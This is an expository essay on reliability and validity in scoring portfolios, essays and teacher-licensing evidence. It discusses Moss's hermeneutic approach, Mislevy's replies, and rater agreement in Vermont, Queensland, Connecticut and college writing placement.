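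As expected, total scores were more reliable than scores on single criteria. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.40 on each of seven criteria, and the criteria all measure one ability with unrelated errors, their totals will correlate at 0.82. Real raters' totals would correlate less strongly, because someone who is too generous on one criterion is probably generous on the next. The total therefore allows a school to say that a pupil did well overall, but not that she solves problems better than she explains them, which a portfolio scored on seven criteria should be able to show.

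*Interim report, the reliability of Vermont portfolio scores* (1994) blamed the writing results on the design and operation of the programme. It suggested defining the types of task more conventionally and simplifying the rubrics, perhaps with a different one for each genre. A separate rubric for poems could make the scores more valid as well as more consistent, since raters would no longer have to decide what "organisation" means in a poem. Limiting portfolios to conventional tasks would also help raters agree, but it would exclude some of the work that portfolios were meant to include.

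Nothing in the Vermont results suggests that the raters' disagreement reflected richer judgement, though in some cases it might have. Neither a parent nor the state can tell from one low score whether the rater noticed something subtle or was tired. *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995), RAND's overview, concludes that the programme had largely failed so far to provide high-quality data on performance, but had shown promising effects on teaching. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1994), in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, report that mathematics teachers had put more emphasis on problem solving and communication, though many felt that other parts of the curriculum had suffered.

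### Training scorers to match benchmarks

The New Standards Project, a partnership of 19 states and six urban school districts, tried to create common standards among people who never met. In *Performance Puzzles*, Resnick (1996) explains that lead teachers chose benchmark papers for each score level and wrote commentaries on them. Trainee scorers discussed these papers, then had to match the benchmark score on 16 out of 20 papers they had not seen. Because scorers learned to match the benchmarks rather than each other, separate groups could work to the same standard. Resnick reports that reliability held up even when scoring took place at many sites.

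This kind of qualifying test somewhat overstates scorers' accuracy. Someone who would match the benchmark on 65% of papers in the long run has about a 12% chance of matching at least 16 in a batch of 20, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in four batches. New Standards also checked scorers from time to time during live scoring, which helps catch those who qualified by luck. The method also assumes that the benchmarks themselves are sound. The Los Angeles Times piece claims that Vermont's teachers disagreed with the experts' benchmark scores more often than they agreed, and that the experts often disagreed with each other. More training to match such benchmarks would have made scores consistent without making them accurate.

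Resnick expected portfolios to be harder to score than single tasks, because pupils submit different work and no benchmark paper will match it directly. The scorer also has to decide whether the whole collection shows all the abilities that matter. Resnick proposed something like British moderation, in which groups of examiners check each other's marks and argue about them to maintain a common standard.

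### What a pupil or a school loses

The harm that low agreement does to pupils is easy to miss in a correlation. Suppose a college admits the top half of applicants on one reader's grade, and readers correlate at 0.31, as Diederich's did. If grades are normally distributed, two readers will put 40% of the applicants in different halves, compared with 50% if each drew lots. For these applicants, admission depends on which reader grades their paper.

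The figure falls to 20% at a correlation of 0.80. A college could reach that correlation with panels of nine untrained readers, or of three if training raised each reader's reliability to 0.60. Most testing programmes can afford only the smaller panel, which is a large part of the case for training. Pupils benefit from the training as long as readers don't learn to ignore things that should count.

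A severe rater can unfairly lower a school's results even when they are averaged over many pupils. Suppose portfolio scores run from 1 to 4 and the random error in each has a standard deviation of 0.8. If a different rater scores each of 40 pupils, the error in the school's average has a standard deviation of about 0.13. But if one rater scores all 40 portfolios and is half a point too severe, the average is half a point too low, and adding pupils won't correct it. In 1993 Vermont's education department hoped to report results for individual schools and districts, so it mattered a great deal how the state assigned portfolios to raters. Spreading each school's portfolios across many raters removes most of this unfairness without changing the scoring criteria.

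Linn and colleagues treat rater training as a matter of fairness because of harms like these. Edward White, a leading advocate of holistic scoring in American colleges, went further and called reliability an indication of a measure's consistency, "or its simple fairness" (quoted in Brown, *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability*).

Brian Huot and Michael Williamson rejected that equation. *Theory Under Construction* reports their argument that White had put a technical issue in ethical terms, and that fairness is a matter of reasonableness, not equality. Huot added that candidates should know the basis on which readers judge them. They are right that a consistent score can be unfair. If every reader deducts two points for a regional dialect in an essay where dialect is appropriate, the deduction is reliable but unfair. But this shows only that consistency is not enough. An applicant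 who fails because she was assigned a severe reader also has a legitimate complaint, which a better definition of the construct would not resolve.

Low reliability can also make a test look fairer to disadvantaged groups than it is. Linn and colleagues report that the difference in passing rates between white and minority candidates did not shrink when California added a performance section to its bar examination in 1984. An analysis by Stephen Klein indicated that, after adjustment for the less reliable grading of the performance section, the racial gap there would be even wider than on the multiple-choice section. The adjustment matters because researchers usually express a gap in standard deviations. Random error spreads out individual scores without changing the groups' averages, so the same difference becomes a smaller fraction of the spread. A true gap of 0.80 standard deviations appears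 as 0.76 when reliability is 0.90, and as 0.57 when it is 0.50. If a test shows a smaller gap on its essay than on its multiple-choice questions, the reason may be only that the essay scores contain more random error.

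## Pamela Moss's case for validity without reliability, and the replies

ETS, Vermont and New Standards all treated disagreement between scorers mainly as a fault to reduce. The education researcher Pamela Moss questioned that starting point in her 1994 *Educational Researcher* article, *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?*, and argued that there can. Test theorists replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition of that word and partly about whether a conclusion should be trusted only if a second person or group, working separately, could reach it too.

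### The argument of the 1994 article

Moss had complained in 1992 that the practice of testing lagged behind its theory. Patricia Lynne, a scholar of writing assessment, recounts the complaint in *Theory Under Construction*. Messick and others had broadened the idea of validity, but researchers went on collecting the same kinds of evidence, such as internal consistency and correlations with other tests. Complex performances do badly on such evidence, which gave standardised tests a lasting advantage. The 1994 article develops this complaint into an argument with five steps:

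1. Test developers usually establish reliability by having people score separate performances without conferring, and without knowing anything else about the candidate, and then checking whether the scores agree.
2. Scores agree most easily when all candidates do the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. A demand for reliability therefore counts against assessments in which pupils choose their own projects, teachers use what they know about a pupil, or readers interpret one piece of work in the light of another.
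4. Reliability matters because it gives grounds for believing a conclusion and protects people from arbitrary treatment.
5. Other procedures can do both of these things.

Moss concludes that assessors should treat reliability as one option, which needs justifying like any other, and not as a precondition for validity.

Most test theorists could accept the first four steps. Vermont illustrates the third, since one suggestion for improving its writing scores was to define the types of task more conventionally. The fifth step is controversial, and Moss supports it by describing a different procedure from hermeneutics.

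### Interpreting the whole file

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, developed around scripture, law and literature. Its best-known idea is the hermeneutic circle: a reader understands a passage through its sentences, but needs some idea of the whole passage to interpret them. She guesses at the meaning of the whole, tests the guess against the parts, and revises her understanding of both.

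Moss gives academic hiring as an example of an assessment that already works this way. Committee members read a candidate's publications, references and teaching record and then debate them, rather than sending each document to a separate outside reader for a score and adding up the results. Lynne notes Moss's point that educators use this method for some of their more important decisions, including hiring and tenure.

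A hypothetical candidate illustrates the circle. Her publication list has a three-year gap, which looks bad on its own. A letter from her former head of department explains that she spent those years building a database of court records. Four of her later papers use it, so those years now look productive. Then a committee member reads the database's documentation and finds that a colleague built most of it. The committee has to reconsider the letter's account of those years, and perhaps its other claims. Someone who saw only the publication list could not have made either revision.

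In Moss's procedure, readers who know the setting interpret all the evidence together, look for evidence against their interpretation, and debate conflicting readings. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, quote her remark that inconsistent performance across tasks "becomes a puzzle to be solved". If a pupil wrote one brilliant essay and one dreadful one, Moss's readers would try to find out why they differ, whereas a conventional scoring programme would average the two scores.

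Moss then bases the warrant, or grounds for trusting the conclusion, on the readers' knowledge of the setting, the variety of the evidence, a practice of challenging first impressions, and a record that lets others trace the conclusion back to the evidence, rather than on agreement between separate scores. Matters and colleagues report that she cites the philosophers Michael Scriven and D. C. Phillips to warn that consensus does not guarantee objectivity, and that objectivity does not guarantee truth.

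Moss does not reject reliability everywhere, and her argument does not require readers to debate the scoring of a multiple-choice test. In a second article, in 1996, she wrote that she wanted to extend educational measurement, not overturn its foundation. Her example was the teaching portfolio. Under the usual method, each reader scores one entry without seeing the others or knowing anything about the teacher. Moss asked whether expert readers who knew the candidate's work across several performances might reach a more valid and fairer decision.

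The hiring example shows that academics trust this procedure with decisions they care about, but not that their trust is justified. Research on job interviews in general gives some reason for doubt, because interviewers who ask planned, job-related questions predict later performance better than those who improvise. However, this finding supports standardising the questions, and interviewers can still discuss the answers before they decide.

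### Whole folios with independent markers

Matters, Pitman and O'Brien worked for the board that ran upper secondary assessment in Queensland, where schools used a method that resembled Moss's in some respects. Students sat no external examinations in school subjects. Teachers judged each student's overall achievement from a folio of work collected over the course, and panels of teachers reviewed folios from across the state. When a student's work was uneven, the teacher had to decide what level the work as a whole represented.

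A 1994 evaluation by Masters and McBryde, summarised by Matters and colleagues, tested whether other people would reach similar judgements. Two markers independently rated each of 546 folios. There were three conditions, and the markers could consult the school's own assessment criteria in only one. The reliability between markers was 0.94 in all three.

This figure weakens the third step of Moss's argument, because these markers interpreted whole folios of varied, school-designed work and still agreed without conferring. Moss's proposal departs from standard practice by using varied tasks, reading all the evidence together, drawing on local knowledge, and having readers discuss the work. Only discussion directly conflicts with independent scoring, and a programme can collect independent judgements before discussion starts.

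The Queensland result may somewhat overstate how well the markers agreed. If the folios covered the full range from very limited to very high achievement, that alone would raise the coefficient. If the folios still carried the teachers' marks and comments, both markers had the same hints. When markers could not see the school's criteria, they also lacked some of the local knowledge that Moss considers important. This did not reduce their agreement, but their judgements might still have been more accurate with that knowledge.

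### Mislevy's two answers

In *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994), the psychometrician Robert Mislevy argued that the answer to Moss's question depends on what "reliability" means. There can be validity without it if it means only particular statistics, such as correlations between raters, because these suit some problems and not others. There can't be if it means the credibility of the evidence for the intended inference. Someone who uncritically accepts mistaken or fraudulent observations may reach the right conclusion by luck, but Mislevy would not call that conclusion valid.

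The first answer is easy to confirm with a group of similar people. Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) point out in *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* that if a group's true scores don't differ at all, the reliability coefficient is zero, no matter how much evidence the test provides about each person. In one of their examples, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 5 and the students' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, so the reliability is 0.80. If a teacher gives the same test to a class whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2, the coefficient drops to 0.14. The scores would be nearly useless for ranking the class, but if everyone's true score is near 70 and the pass mark is 50, they are strong evidence that everyone should pass.

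Two witnesses illustrate the second answer. They tell an investigator that a driver went through a red light. Before hearing them, she thought it equally likely that the light was red or green. Each witness would say "red" 80% of the time if it was red and 30% of the time if it was green. After one witness says "red", Bayes' theorem gives:

probability of red = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 0.73

If the second witness saw the light for himself and also says "red", the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88. But if he is only repeating what the first witness told him, the probability doesn't change.

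| Second witness | How often the two accounts match | Probability of red if both say "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the light independently | 63% | 0.88 |
| Repeats the first witness | 100% | 0.73 |

The witnesses who always agree give the investigator less evidence than the pair who often disagree. Agreement is informative only when the witnesses could have disagreed. The investigator can't tell whether they could have from the correlation between their accounts, and has to know how each came to believe that the light was red.

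The example also supports Moss. If two independent witnesses contradict each other, the probability of red is 0.43, so the investigator has learned almost nothing. Suppose she then discovers that the one who said "green" was standing behind a lorry and guessed. She can discard his account, and the probability returns to 0.73. By investigating the disagreement, she recovers information she would have lost by averaging the two accounts.

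Evidence can also be credible when each source provides different information. The hiring committee might use a collaborator's letter and the dated drafts of the grant application to confirm that a candidate led a project. The collaborator explains who made the decisions, and the drafts show who did the writing. Nobody would calculate a correlation between the two, but the committee still has to ask whether the collaborator had a motive to exaggerate, which is a question about reliability in Mislevy's broad sense.

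Mislevy and colleagues apply this reasoning to raters. If a school relies on Jim's rating of Sue's essay instead of reading the essay, Jim's judgement becomes an extra step between the essay and the conclusion about Sue, and the school needs some reason to trust that judgement. The same applies to a committee member who relies on a colleague's summary of the candidate's book.

### When the standard procedure does not fit

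A statistical model can also flag the puzzles that Moss wants readers to solve. In Mislevy and colleagues' example, the average student's true score is 50, and Sue scores 70, 75 and 85 on three versions of a test. The model combines her scores with what is known about students in general and estimates her true score at 74.6, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Richard scores 70, 75 and 10. The same formula estimates his true score at about 51.5, with the same standard deviation, so on these figures alone he is an average student and his estimate is as precise as Sue's.

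Neither part of that description is believable. Under the model, a pattern as uneven as Richard's would occur less than once in a billion cases. So the model doesn't apply to him, and someone should find out what happened in the third test. He may have been ill or marked his answers in the wrong column.

Mislevy and colleagues therefore want assessment programmes to use a common argument for most candidates and to identify the few who need individual attention. They defend standardisation because it saves time and money. In the O. J. Simpson murder case, assembling the evidence and building the arguments took more than a year and cost millions of dollars. A testing programme can instead work out in advance what evidence to collect and why it supports the conclusion, then reuse that reasoning for thousands of people.

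Mislevy and colleagues want to standardise the structure of the argument while letting the work itself vary. In the Advanced Placement Studio Art portfolio, students have an almost free choice of medium, theme and style, but the programme explains in detail which qualities they must show and how raters will judge them. This brings Mislevy and colleagues considerably closer to Moss, but the two sides still differ over who should get the expensive individual reading. Mislevy and colleagues would give it to candidates whose results look odd, whereas Moss would consider giving it to everyone when the decision is important enough.

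Neither policy is always better. The standard procedure can miss someone whose scores are consistent but misleading. In another of their examples, Sue's essay on Hamlet uses three well-chosen incidents, but it closely resembles a published study guide. Her scores might look normal, and only a reader who knew the guide, or knew Sue, would suspect anything.

### What the word does

Li (2003) argues in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity* that incompatible definitions of reliability have caused unnecessary controversy, and proposes defining the term conceptually, independently of any particular statistical model.

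A hypothetical firm needs advisers who speak French and know tax law, and it values the two skills equally. Its test has one part for each skill, and each part measures its skill perfectly, so anyone who retook the test would get the same score. The total score is a perfect measure of what the firm wants. But the two skills are unrelated among the applicants, so the parts don't correlate, and Cronbach's alpha calculated from them is zero. If reliability means alpha, the test is perfectly valid but has no reliability. If it means the consistency of scores across retests, reliability is 1 and doesn't conflict with validity. The attenuation paradox is harder to dismiss, because it remains even when everyone agrees on the definitions.

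Defining a term differently can remove a contradiction without settling whether a licensing board should let its readers confer. A short article by Mislevy (2004), again titled *Can There Be Reliability without "Reliability"?*, appeared in the same journal as Li's. Moss's reply followed in the same issue. Its title, *The Meaning and Consequences of "Reliability"* (2004), refers to both what the word means and what happens when people use it.

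The consequences of saying that validity requires reliability depend on how people define reliability. In Mislevy's broad sense, hardly anyone would deny the claim, since it only means that conclusions need credible evidence. But an official who reads that reliability is necessary will probably ask for a correlation between raters, the usual way to show it, and so enforce a narrower definition than the one that makes the claim true.

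In the 1990s, Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky worked on an assessment for the National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, which certifies experienced American teachers. According to Lynne, they had judges write interpretive summaries of each teacher's work. Judges had tended to look for surface features that matched the rubric when they gave numerical ratings, but they took more notes and referred to more specifics when they wrote summaries. The Board needed scores, however, so Delandshere and Petrosky wrote rubrics to convert the summaries into numbers, a process they found "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist".

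More notes are a sign of closer reading, but they don't prove that the summaries led to better certification decisions. The example still supports Moss's concern about consequences, because the demand for scores affected what the judges produced without anyone having to argue that scores were the most credible form of evidence.

### Whether a second committee would have to agree

With the broad definition settled, Moss and Mislevy agree that conclusions need credible evidence, that correlations between raters are only one way to assess that evidence, and that someone should investigate conflicting evidence. A question remains about independent replication, in which other people judge the same candidate without knowing the first result.

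The ceiling on validity applies to committees as well as to individual scorers. If two interchangeable committees rank the same applicants and their rankings don't correlate, neither ranking can be expected to correlate with later performance, however long and thoughtful the discussions were. But the ceiling depends on agreement between committees, and the members of each one may disagree a good deal before their discussion. If individual members' ratings correlate at only 0.31, as those of Diederich's readers did, the average of five members' ratings has a reliability of 0.69 and can have a validity of up to 0.83.

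Discussion could make the committee better or worse than that average. If a member points out the colleague's role in building the database, everyone's judgement may improve. But if the other four defer to the chair, the committee's decision is only as reliable as the chair's own rating, 0.31, even though the minutes record unanimous agreement. Their agreement is like that of the witnesses who always match. Asking members to write down their judgements before they meet takes little effort and preserves evidence that discussion would otherwise erase.

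Moss has a good answer when the readers are not interchangeable. Matters and colleagues attribute to her a concept of reliability as consistency among measures "intended as interchangeable". Suppose that success in a job depends equally on research and teaching, and that the two are unrelated among the applicants. One committee sees only the research, the other only the teaching, and each judges what it sees perfectly. Their rankings are uncorrelated, yet each correlates with later success at 0.71. A joint committee that weighted research and teaching equally would reach a correlation of 1. The ceiling on validity doesn't rule this out, because the committees are measuring different things.

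An applicant might still object to being judged by only one committee. If each committee accepted the half of the applicants it rated higher, the two would disagree about half of them, as often as two lotteries would. Both committees are right about something, but a candidate who faces only one could lose the job because of which one it was. So even when readers complement each other, an institution has a reason to find out how much its decisions depend on who is on the committee, and to combine the readers' different kinds of knowledge.

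Lee and Harris let the investigator decide what counts as a repetition, so a university could define it as a second committee, with the same mix of expertise, that reads the same files and holds its own discussion. This would test Moss's procedure without making readers score separate pieces in isolation. It would be expensive, and many universities that use hiring committees have probably never tried it.

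### Shared prejudice and outside checks

If every committee undervalues applicants from little-known universities, a second committee will only confirm the first one's mistake, just as extra readers confirmed the shared liking for long essays. Moss's warning that consensus doesn't guarantee objectivity therefore applies to her own procedure as well as conventional scoring.

Philosophers of hermeneutics have argued about the same difficulty. Hans-Georg Gadamer held that interpreters always start from inherited assumptions and can correct them by taking seriously what the text or the other person says. Jürgen Habermas objected that a tradition can distort a conversation in ways participants cannot see from within. A committee's search for disconfirming evidence helps only if at least one member recognises that evidence.

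A committee could invite readers from outside its tradition and require a written answer to their objections. This might expose an assumption that would never show up in an agreement statistic. But it depends on the outsiders being willing to speak and the others to listen, and junior members of a department may have good reasons to keep quiet.

Conventional scoring makes a pattern of prejudice easier to detect. To test whether readers favour famous universities, an investigator could give them similar files, each randomly labelled with the name of a famous or an obscure university. If prejudice against the obscure university lowers ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, she would need about 175 independent ratings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. A large testing programme collects that many in a morning, but a committee that compares six finalists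 a year would need decades, during which its members would change.

An outside auditor can check ordinary scores by having new readers rescore a sample and comparing the results. To audit a hermeneutic decision, she starts from the written record, where she can check whether each claim has support in the file, whether the readers addressed the evidence against it, and whether they applied the same standard to other candidates. This tells her more about an individual case than a pair of scores would. In the invented hiring case, she could see whether the committee discounted the letter after reading the database's documentation.

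The record may not show the committee's real reasons. Members can agree on a candidate because they liked her and then write down respectable reasons. An auditor who finds those reasons persuasive has learned that someone could defend the decision, but not whether another committee would have made it. To find that out, the auditor would have to send a sample of files to a second committee without the first one's verdicts. If the two committees agreed on 45 of 50 files, the long-run rate of agreement would probably lie between 78% and 97%, and the auditor would still have to allow for agreement by chance.

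Disagreement would not necessarily show that either committee had done its work badly. In *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, Schutz and Moss (2004) examined how readers evaluated teachers' portfolios and recognised that richer evidence is harder to interpret. But an institution that makes one decision per person still needs a rule for such disagreements, such as a third reading, an appeal, or a request for more evidence.

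### Lynne's objection

Patricia Lynne argues that the challenge to reliability doesn't go far enough. In *Theory Under Construction* she discusses writing scholars who adopted the newer theory of validity from educational measurement while arguing that they could set reliability aside. Brian Huot, for example, held that reliability becomes moot when teachers who know the local courses judge writing in its context. In his view, conventional scoring removes an essay's context and then has to recreate it by training the readers.

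Lynne doubts that anyone can drop reliability easily. Standard theory still treats it as a condition for validity, so scholars who borrow one term will face questions about the other. Critics can accuse them of misusing the principles and demand that they redesign their assessments to comply. Moss's alternatives don't remove this pressure, since she explicitly declined to overturn reliability. Writing in the early 2000s, Lynne found that most American states tested writing directly but still relied on trained and calibrated raters, and that the alternatives had not reached the establishment.

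Lynne's example is the National Board, which revised the assessment that Delandshere and Petrosky had worked on. Candidates had previously answered four 90-minute questions using material they received in advance, but from 2002 they answered six 30-minute questions on material they had not seen. The Board still had each entry scored separately on a four-point rubric. Lynne considers the change in questions a retreat, because teachers don't usually plan lessons without preparation. The six questions may have made the results easier to generalise because they sampled more topics, but they left out most of the preparation that teaching involves.

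Lynne is right that Moss's argument did not change institutions' requirement for reliability. A state education department that requires a reliability coefficient will not waive it because a philosopher has described another kind of justification. Lynne wants writing scholars to develop standards from what they know about literacy instead of borrowing them from measurement. Such standards might lead to fairer evaluation of unconventional tasks, but an applicant rejected by one panel could still ask whether a second panel would have accepted her.

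## Judging by discussion in teacher licensing and college writing programs

When Pamela Moss and her colleagues tried out her interpretive approach in teacher licensing, they had more than one panel judge the same candidate, on a small scale. They worked with the Interstate New Teacher Assessment and Support Consortium (INTASC), through which a group of American states developed standards and portfolios for teachers in their first three years. *An integrative approach to portfolio evaluation for teacher licensure* (Moss, Schutz and Collins, 1998) describes the aim, which was for experienced teachers to discuss several kinds of evidence about a candidate and combine them into one sound conclusion. Ten states helped to develop the portfolio, but Schutz and Moss report that by 2004 only Connecticut used portfolios in licensing decisions.

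### Three readings of one portfolio

An INTASC portfolio covers one or two units of teaching, or eight to ten hours of lessons. It contains a description of the class, lesson plans, videotapes, samples of marked work and the teacher's own analysis. Because these materials all concern the same lessons, a program can't easily divide them among readers.

The scoring procedure combined discussion with a good deal of standardisation. The readers were experienced teachers of the same subject who had trained on benchmark portfolios and then passed a test on two more. For each portfolio, they answered a fixed set of guiding questions based on the standards, noted the evidence for each answer, summarised it in a "pattern statement" and chose an overall level from 1 to 4, with 2 as the pass mark. Each reader worked through the portfolio first, and then each pair compared notes and settled on a score.

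In a Connecticut field test, three pairs of readers reviewed the same portfolio without contact between pairs. Schutz and Moss collected the readers' notes, transcripts of each pair's discussion and a separate interview with each reader. They sorted this material by theme and compared how the pairs had interpreted the same evidence.

The portfolio came from a man who taught reading to 18 seventh-graders in a city school. In his unit on the civil rights movement, pupils watched videos, read about school desegregation and wrote persuasive letters to the mayor. One pair gave the portfolio a 1, which meant he could not get a licence until he repeated the assessment and did better. Another pair gave it a 3, and the last gave it a 4, the highest level.

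The pairs had noticed much the same things:

| Evidence | Pair that gave a 1 | Pair that gave a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The "discussion" on video was mostly question and answer | Began to doubt the other discussions listed in his daily log | Disliked it, but gave credit for questions that asked pupils to imagine themselves in President Eisenhower's position |
| He often mentioned his slower pupils | Thought he expected too little of them | Thought he was making sure that nobody fell behind |
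| He took part when pupils criticised each other's papers | Thought he could not give up control | Thought he trusted his pupils and stayed out of their way |

Schutz and Moss call these overall interpretations "stories" and argue that readers can't avoid forming them, because the meaning of each piece of evidence depends on the rest. In their 1998 work with Collins, they found that a pair's early interpretations often "cascade", affecting how the pair reads later evidence. They don't regard this as prejudice, since all three pairs acknowledged evidence that went against their conclusions.

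But a story's coherence is weak evidence that it is right. Schutz and Moss describe an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions over an intercom about a personal problem. The answers came in random order, yet nearly all the students made sense of them, sometimes by reinterpreting an earlier answer.

Schutz and Moss attribute most of the disagreement over the civil rights portfolio to the different stories readers built from it, rather than to different values or overlooked evidence. That explanation may be a little too simple. One reader in the pair that gave a 4 said she made allowances because the pupils were only in seventh grade, and the other pairs mentioned none. This is a difference over how high to set the standard, which more training might reduce.

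On a second portfolio, all three pairs gave a 1 for very similar reasons. The two cases can't be combined into a rate of agreement, because the trainers had picked the civil rights portfolio as hard to score and the other as a clear example of its level. But at least in these two cases, the trainers could tell which portfolio would give readers trouble.

### What the agreed scores concealed

The transcripts contain very few clear disagreements within pairs. Trainers had told the readers to respect differences, but partners quickly adopted each other's way of seeing the portfolio, partly because they had little time. In the separate interviews, four of the six readers said the civil rights portfolio might deserve a different score from the one they had agreed on.

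One of them belonged to the pair that failed the teacher. She thought his portfolio was a high 1, almost a 2, and a 2 would have passed. She had much less teaching experience than her partner, and Schutz and Moss think she might have given a higher score in a more equal pair. In the pair that gave a 4, one reader hesitated between 3 and 4 until her partner's evidence convinced her. The first reader may have deferred to her partner and the second may have been persuaded, but each pair's final record is a single agreed score. Even the readers' initial notes were not fully independent, because partners watched the videotapes together and occasionally commented as they worked.

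Ordinary double scoring might have missed the problem too. If the programme had used only two of these three pairs, chosen at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of drawing the 3 and the 4. Both are passes, and many programmes accept scores one point apart. Schutz and Moss add that the usual ways of improving agreement, such as giving different parts of a portfolio to different readers, make conflicting evidence harder to notice. A reader who sees only the teacher's commentary can't tell that it doesn't match the video.

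There is very little evidence on whether discussion leads to better licensing decisions. Wilson, Hallam and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the Validity of Portfolio Assessments for Licensure Decisions*, examined how portfolio scores relate to tests of teachers' knowledge and to changes in student achievement. These are the right kinds of measures for judging the scores, but the comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the portfolio itself. To do that, a state would have to compare scores reached through discussion with the average of independent scores. Suppose discussion raised the correlation with a later measure of teaching from 0.30 to 0.35. If each method were used with a different group of teachers, the state would need about 5,000 teachers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. Scoring the same portfolios both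 ways would require fewer teachers.

### What a licensing body could do

Schutz and Moss want readers to flag a portfolio when the evidence supports more than one reasonable conclusion. The National Board, by contrast, gives even its problematic training portfolios a predetermined score, and its trainers follow a script in which they announce "the true score". A licensing body could send a flagged portfolio for a longer reading, interview the candidate, ask for more evidence, or let the score stand and use the flag only for research.

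More evidence won't always help, since it can introduce new conflicts. For such cases, Schutz and Moss suggest that a larger committee representing the profession make an ethical decision under uncertainty instead of looking for the correct score. The decision would then depend partly on the consequences of failing. Under Connecticut's plan, a teacher who failed in the second year would stay in the programme and could try again, while one who failed in the third year would have to complete more course work or a field placement and then reapply for the initial licence. A committee might reasonably ask a second-year teacher to repeat the assessment but hesitate to fail a third-year teacher on the same evidence.

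The amount of work depends mainly on how many portfolios the readers flag. Suppose a state has 1,000 portfolios and assigns each to two readers, who spend five hours apiece on it, for a total of 10,000 hours. If the readers flag one in ten, and each member of a five-person committee spends another five hours on each flagged portfolio, the work increases by 2,500 hours, or 25%. If they flag four in ten, the total doubles to 20,000 hours.

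Relying on appeals would be cheaper, because the state would reread only the portfolios of people who complained. But teachers who pass don't appeal, so this would correct only wrongful failures. If the civil rights teacher did not deserve his licence, his pupils had no way to challenge the pair that gave him a 4. Written reasons help a failed candidate see what to contest, but they may embarrass the licensing body if another pair has written an equally careful case for passing him. Colleges face legal risks as well. *Moving Beyond Holistic Scoring Through Validity Inquiry* (O'Neill, 2024) cites William Lutz's warning that few academics realise they can be liable for placement and exit tests.

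### Bob Broad's map of what readers value

A written reason may also leave out the criterion that decided the case. Bob Broad, the critic of Diederich's 1961 study, called portfolio scoring "a contradiction in terms" in the title of a 1994 essay. For his book *What We Really Value* (2003), he studied the first-year writing programme at an institution he called City University. Its teachers discussed sample texts in large meetings and then met in groups of three to decide which portfolios should pass.

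Broad recorded the discussions, interviewed participants and coded the remarks in which they explained their judgements. He found dozens of criteria, many more than the programme's official guidelines listed. Some concerned the text, such as whether it was interesting or showed the writer learning something. Others concerned the setting, such as what the course was supposed to achieve at that point in the term. Readers also imagined what the portfolio's writer was like and took that into account.

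He called his method dynamic criteria mapping. A programme records its readers as they discuss student work, groups the reasons they give, and maps how those reasons relate. Its teachers then debate the map and decide which criteria to keep. They can publish the result so that students know how readers will judge their work.

The debate is essential, because readers can use a criterion that isn't legitimate. If they often reward writers for taking intellectual risks and the rubric doesn't mention risk, the rubric probably leaves out part of the construct. But readers who are more lenient when they imagine a hard-working student may be adding something irrelevant. The map would show both habits in the same way, so the teachers would have to argue about which to keep. The map would also miss anything readers were unwilling to say in front of colleagues. Broad studied what teachers valued, not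 whether the students they passed later wrote better than those they failed.

### Expert readers who decide separately

At the University of Pittsburgh, William L. Smith looked for evidence that placement decisions were correct. He ran the test that placed new students in writing courses, which gave them two hours to write about a short passage. Course A was for students with serious difficulties in both reading and writing, and course B was for students whose writing problems did not come from their reading. Most students took course C, and the strongest writers were exempt. Under the system Smith inherited, two trained raters independently chose among these four options, and a third settled any disagreement. Averaging the raters' choices would have made no sense, because one vote for A and one for C are not evidence that a student belongs in B.

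Smith studied the disagreements and found that raters were most consistent about the course they had taught most recently. This experience seemed to affect their decisions more than calibration did. *Wrestling with Positivism* describes his 1993 analysis of eight years of placements, in which raters who had recently taught the relevant courses agreed more than raters who had only had calibration training.

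Smith therefore asked each reader whether the student belonged in the course the reader had just taught. If the reader said yes, another recent teacher of that course read the essay. If not, the reader said whether the student needed a higher or lower course, and the essay went to someone who had taught that course. Readers could also reliably identify students who fell between two courses. Smith put these students in the higher course, but those between C and exemption took C. These borderline students failed no more often than their classmates, although their teachers still considered them marginal.

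This system relied on local knowledge, as Moss recommends, but not on discussion. Readers made their decisions separately, so a senior colleague had no chance to persuade them to change their minds. Huot had called reliability moot for teachers who know the courses, but Smith's results suggest that such teachers can do well on an ordinary test of agreement.

Smith compared several measures of whether placements were correct, including first-week transfers, final grades, students' opinions, and teachers' opinions of how well each student fitted the course. Transfers alone would have underestimated the errors, because a teacher who sent one student away might receive another in return. Smith concluded that the best single measure was the teacher's opinion in weeks three to five of a 15-week term. Before that, teachers had seen too little work, and later they tended to judge the student's performance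 instead of whether the placement was right. O'Neill reports that the expert system misplaced fewer than 3% of students.

How impressive a 3% error rate is depends on the mix of students. If 80% of them belonged in course C, putting everyone there would misplace 20%, so 3% would be a large improvement, but if 95% belonged there, it would be a small one. The teachers who judged the placements also knew which course each student was in and came from the same staff as the readers, so they may have shared the readers' mistakes. Nobody could see how a student placed in B would have done in C. A college could find out by randomly assigning borderline students to the higher or lower course, which would be easier to defend than randomising students with a clear placement.

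Smith's method needs an unusual timetable, in which each teacher teaches only one of the courses in a given term. *Wrestling with Positivism* also describes a less demanding arrangement at Washington State University. The first readers there decided only whether a student obviously belonged in the regular course. More experienced staff then read the remaining essays and chose among all the other options, from basic writing to exemption. This reserves the more experienced readers for the difficult cases, as Schutz and Moss hoped to do with flagged portfolios.

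### Suellen Shay on why academics agree

Elsewhere in universities, markers rarely have a system like Smith's. *Validating academic assessment* (Graaff, Reed and Shay, 2004) draws on Suellen Shay's research into how academics mark complex work such as honours projects. Shay explains their agreements and disagreements sociologically. Most young academics learn to mark by doing it, with few guidelines or mentors, and explicit criteria can't capture everything they come to rely on. She thinks complete consensus on objective criteria is no longer a realistic goal, but academics can still reach defensible judgements by discussing particular cases with one another.

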